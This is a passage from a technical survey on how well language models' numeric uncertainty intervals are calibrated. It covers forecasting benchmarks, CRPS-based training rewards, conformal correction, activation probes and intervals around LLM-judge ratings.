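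### Larger models and real forecasts

More capable models give better-calibrated intervals, but none of the 11 models tested in *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) reached 90% coverage with its 90% intervals. The models answered 1,000 numeric questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The correct answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models could search a collection of articles from before that period. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with 79.1% of its intervals containing the correct answer, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%.

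Some of the questions were easier than real forecasts because a model could look up the answers. Of the three printed examples, one asks for the death toll of an Air India crash in June 2025, and another asks for a climate finance commitment that governments agreed to in 2024. Coverage on questions about the future may therefore be lower than these figures.

For most models, coverage fell as the answers grew, from more than 80% on answers between 1 and 10 to less than 65% on those above 100,000. Several models also had poor log interval scores on answers between 0 and 1. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that proportions are harder for models to reason about, though the log scale also worsens these scores by magnifying small absolute errors in that range.

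Unlike the models in FermiEval, these models widened their intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, but not by enough. The shortfall was largest at 95%. GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75% to 68% when no level was stated. That drop isn't evidence of overconfidence, because without a stated level there is no target coverage to compare it with.

More reasoning helped some models. These are the coverage rates of 90% intervals when the prompt included background information but no search tool:

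| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

With 1,000 questions, a difference of one or two points could be chance, so only Opus 4.5 clearly improved.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate statistics such as the percentage of Germans with an extremely high score for conscientiousness. The models' 95% intervals contained the true figure only 9–44% of the time. Larger models did better, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 against 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning effort had no consistent benefit. It widened the intervals relative to the estimates but did not significantly raise coverage.

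The phrase "a 95% confidence interval" in the sample prompt may be partly responsible for the poor coverage. In a survey report, an interval like this around a population percentage describes sampling error, which is small when thousands of people have answered. A model that gave that interval, instead of one that reflected its own uncertainty, would have very poor coverage. Asking for a range that has a 95% chance of containing the published figure would remove the ambiguity.

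A question about the future normally has one outcome, so a single miss could be bad luck. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having models forecast simulated worlds, then replaying each one 1,000 times from the same point. This lets the researchers compare a forecast with the true probabilities, as in *LifeEval*, instead of with one outcome. In FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete, the ranges between the models' 5th and 95th percentiles should have contained 90% of the outcomes but contained 22–77%, depending on the model.

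None of the 24 models beat a simple baseline that took the current value and added the change seen in other games. The best model's normalized CRPS, after subtracting the score of the true distribution, was 0.402, compared with 0.070 for the baseline. The comparison favored the baseline, which drew on other games, while the models saw only a report on the first 60 turns. In a city simulator, 11 of the 24 models beat the same kind of baseline. Lee and colleagues requested the lowest reasoning setting available, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

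In FreeCiv, the models underestimated how much growing quantities would grow. Outcomes should exceed a forecast's 75th percentile 25% of the time, but 150 turns ahead they did so 56% of the time. The same thing happened with real data on measles in American states between 1928 and 1962, where case counts 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time. Widening the interval on both sides would be a wasteful fix, since nearly all the errors are at the upper end.

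Intervals can also fall short of their stated coverage when a model has data to work from. In *CausalDS* (2026), AI agents analysed datasets to estimate the effect of one variable on another, and every model's 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Flawed distributions can still be useful as a starting point. *OpenEstimate* (2025) asks models for distributions over 178 real-world statistics, and reports that combining these distributions with data tended to give more accurate estimates than starting from an uninformative distribution.

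### Training on the distribution score

The usual reward for numeric answers makes calibration worse. If a model earns minus the squared error for each answer *p* that it samples, its expected loss is

$$E[(p-y)^2] = (\bar p-\bar y)^2 + \text{Var}(p) + \text{Var}(y),$$

where the bars denote means. The model cannot change Var(*y*), but it can reduce Var(*p*) to zero by giving the same answer every time. Training therefore removes the spread that would have indicated uncertainty.

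Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, reward a group of *K* sampled answers together, using the CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |p_k-y| - \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k,j}|p_k-p_j|.$$

The first term is the average error, and the second lowers the score according to how spread out the answers are. Each answer's reward is the amount by which the CRPS, where lower is better, would rise without it. In the paper's example, the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS of the three together is 2 − 1.11 = 0.89. Without the 3 it would be 1.00, and without either the 4 or the 8 it would be 1.25. The 8 has the largest error, but its reward is 0.36, the same as the 4's and more than three times the 3's, because it is the only answer above the true value.

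They trained Qwen3-4B to predict the speed and memory use of programs and the properties of molecules. With the distribution reward, the coverage of 90% intervals was off by an average of 3 percentage points across five datasets, compared with 15 after ordinary fine-tuning and 42 with the squared-error reward. These figures were measured after rescaling each method's variance, so they don't show how good the raw samples were. The 42-point error must come mostly from intervals that were too narrow, because coverage cannot exceed 90% by more than 10 points. The distribution reward also improved accuracy. On program speed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.66, up from 0.60 with the squared-error reward.

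The formula is slightly biased toward overconfidence because it counts the zero distance between each answer and itself. With the 12 samples used, a model with normally distributed answers would do best with a standard deviation about 15% too small. Dividing by 2*K*(*K* − 1) instead of 2*K*² would remove the bias.

A reward of this kind avoids the conflict found in partial credit, where a model could gain by giving a worse but more predictable answer, because the distribution is itself the answer and a proper score evaluates all of it. Qin and Andriushchenko propose the log interval score as a reward for forecasting, and it would have the same advantage.

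### Correcting intervals with labelled examples

Intervals have their own form of post-hoc calibration, called conformal prediction. The common version, split conformal prediction, takes a set of labelled examples, measures how much wider the intervals would have had to be, and widens new ones by that amount. Suppose a researcher wants 80% intervals for politeness ratings and has nine texts with human ratings that played no part in building the system:

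1. Ask the model for an 80% interval for each text.
2. Compute *s* = max(*l* − *y*, *y* − *u*) for each. If the model gives 50 to 70 and the human rating is 79, *s* is 9. If the rating is 62, *s* is −8, because the nearer bound is 8 points away.
3. Sort the results. Say they are −8, −6, −5, −3, −1, 2, 4, 9 and 15. Five are negative, so the raw intervals covered only 56% of the ratings.
4. Pick the *k*th smallest, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth value is 9.
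5. Widen every new interval by 9 points on each side, so that 50 to 70 becomes 41 to 79.

Whatever the model, if a new text is of the same kind as the nine, its value of *s* is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten values. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest of the original nine, and whenever it is, the corrected interval contains the rating. If the model had been underconfident, the chosen value would have been negative and the correction would have narrowed the intervals.

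This guarantee is an average over possible sets of labelled examples, so coverage with any one set can fall below the target. With nine examples, the true coverage of the corrected intervals has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points around 80%. With 99 examples it is 4 points, and with 999 it is just over 1. The method also needs at least 19 examples for 95% intervals and 99 for 99% intervals, since otherwise *k* is larger than *n*. Hobor and colleagues flag groups with fewer than 15 examples as too small for their 95% intervals, but groups of 15 to 18 are also too small.

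The guarantee is also an average over questions, so corrected 90% intervals might cover 98% of small quantities and 82% of large ones without the procedure revealing it. Fitting a separate correction for each kind of question solves this if each kind has enough labels. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the labelled ones. A correction fitted on politeness has no guarantee on hate speech, just as Platt scaling fitted at one base rate fails at another.

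Hobor and colleagues scale the correction to each interval's width, since adding the same amount to every interval makes little sense when some answers are percentages and others are salaries. They divide each error by the width of its stated interval, sort the results, and choose one value. Multiplying that value by a new interval's width gives the distance from the estimate to each corrected bound. If the chosen value is 2, a stated range of 20% to 30% around an estimate of 25% becomes 5% to 45%, and a salary range $10,000 wide becomes $40,000 wide. This method brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. When the errors are mostly on one side, as in ForecastBench-Sim, a researcher can instead compute a separate correction for each bound.

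In FermiEval, conformal correction brought coverage close to the requested level for every model and improved every interval score (lower is better). On average over the three models, scores fell by 59% at the 99% level and by 25% at the 90% level. The 54% drop given in the paper's abstract is the 99%-level figure for GPT-4o-mini alone.

### Intervals from token probabilities and activations

For GPT-4o-mini, *LLMs are Overconfident* also built intervals without asking for any. The model gives its answer as a single power of ten, and the researchers read the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. They keep the most probable integers until their total reaches the target, such as 90%, and take the interval from the smallest to the largest of these. The table gives average interval scores, with coverage in brackets:

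| Level | Stated interval | Token probabilities | Stated interval after conformal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 (63%) | 33.3 (85%) | 20.8 |
| 95% | 55.6 (59%) | 52.7 (89%) | 42.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 (64%) | 191.0 (90%) | 109.0 |

Intervals built from token probabilities covered far more answers than the stated intervals did. But their score at the 90% level was worse, so many of them must have been very wide or missed the answer by a long way. This construction can widen an interval greatly to include a small amount of probability. If a model assigns 0.60 to 10⁶, 0.25 to 10⁷ and 0.10 to 10¹⁵, the 90% interval runs from 10⁶ to 10¹⁵, even though the model assigns almost no probability to most of that range. Cutting 5% from each end of the distribution would generally score better, because the interval score rewards reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles.

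Most numbers take several tokens, so estimating a model's distribution over them usually requires many samples. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) try to estimate it from a single pass. They gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and recorded its activations (the internal values it computes while reading) just before it would have written the next number. Then they trained a small network, called a probe, to predict seven quantiles of the numbers the model would produce, using 100 samples per series as the training target. To handle numbers of very different sizes, the probe predicts the order of magnitude separately from the digits.

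On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples. On real data such as airline passenger counts, coverage depended on how closely the probe's training data matched the test:

| Probe's training data | Coverage of 90% intervals on real series |
|---|---|
| Series from the same collections | 88.5% |
| Series from other collections | 82.1% |
| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

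These percentages refer to the model's own samples, not to the true next values. A perfect probe would reproduce the model's belief, including its mistakes, so its interval can be narrow and still miss the true value, just as samples can agree and be wrong. Piskorz and colleagues did compare point predictions with the true values, and the probe was about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples, so it can replace sampling and use less compute. To get intervals that cover the true values, a researcher would still have to correct the probe's output with real outcomes, for example by the conformal method.

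### Intervals around judge ratings

On subjective tasks, the interval has to contain a human score. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to rate summaries and reasoning from 1 to 5. It took each judge's log probabilities for the five possible ratings, fitted a statistical model that turns these into a range of human scores, and applied a conformal correction with a target of 90% coverage. It compared nine methods, each on 30 random splits of the data, with half used for calibration and half for testing.

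For summaries of news articles, the target was the average score from three people. The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using the method described in the paper as the best compromise between width and coverage. The right-hand columns compare first the judge's raw rating and then the interval's midpoint with the human average.

| Quality rated | Width | Coverage | Judge's rank correlation with humans | Squared error: raw rating | Squared error: midpoint |
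|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69 | 90.4% | 0.47 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| Fluency | 0.89 | 90.1% | 0.39 | 2.84 | 0.37 |
| Relevance | 2.00 | 89.8% | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 2.30 | 90.1% | 0.55 | 1.01 | 0.60 |

Coverage is almost exactly right, but a 2.3-point interval takes up more than half of a scale that spans 4 points.

Fluency and consistency have the narrowest intervals, more likely because people gave most summaries similar scores for these qualities than because the judge is confident. A narrow range then contains nearly all the scores whatever the judge does. Sheng and colleagues read narrow intervals as a sign of confidence, especially about fluency, but the correlations show that the judge ranks summaries least accurately on these two qualities. A baseline that gives every summary the same interval, taken from the human scores in the calibration half, would show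 how much the judge contributes.

The midpoints are much closer to the human scores than the raw ratings, because fitting to human scores also corrects how the judge uses the scale, as in the depression ratings described earlier. On fluency, the rank correlation hardly changed while the squared error fell by 87%.

Sheng and colleagues round each bound of an interval to the nearest score that human ratings can produce. The average of three whole-number ratings, for example, can be 4.33, 4.67 or 5 but nothing in between, so an interval from 4.6 to 4.9 becomes 4.67 to 5. Rounding can add a possible score at either end of the interval but never removes one. On one set of reasoning problems, it raised a method's coverage from 86.0% to 95.5% without changing the average width.

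Before rounding, coverage was poor on the reasoning datasets, which have only about 200 examples each. One method covered 69–82% of the human scores there. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the small samples, but sample size can't fully explain it. The conformal guarantee holds on average for samples of any size, and these figures are averages over 30 splits, so some condition of the guarantee must have been violated. The method may have used the same examples to fit the statistical model and to measure its errors, which makes the errors look too small, especially when there are few examples.

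Noise in the human scores also limits how narrow an interval can be. If individual ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, as in the earlier example, even a perfect judge would need an interval extending 19 points on either side of its estimate to contain the average of three ratings 90% of the time.
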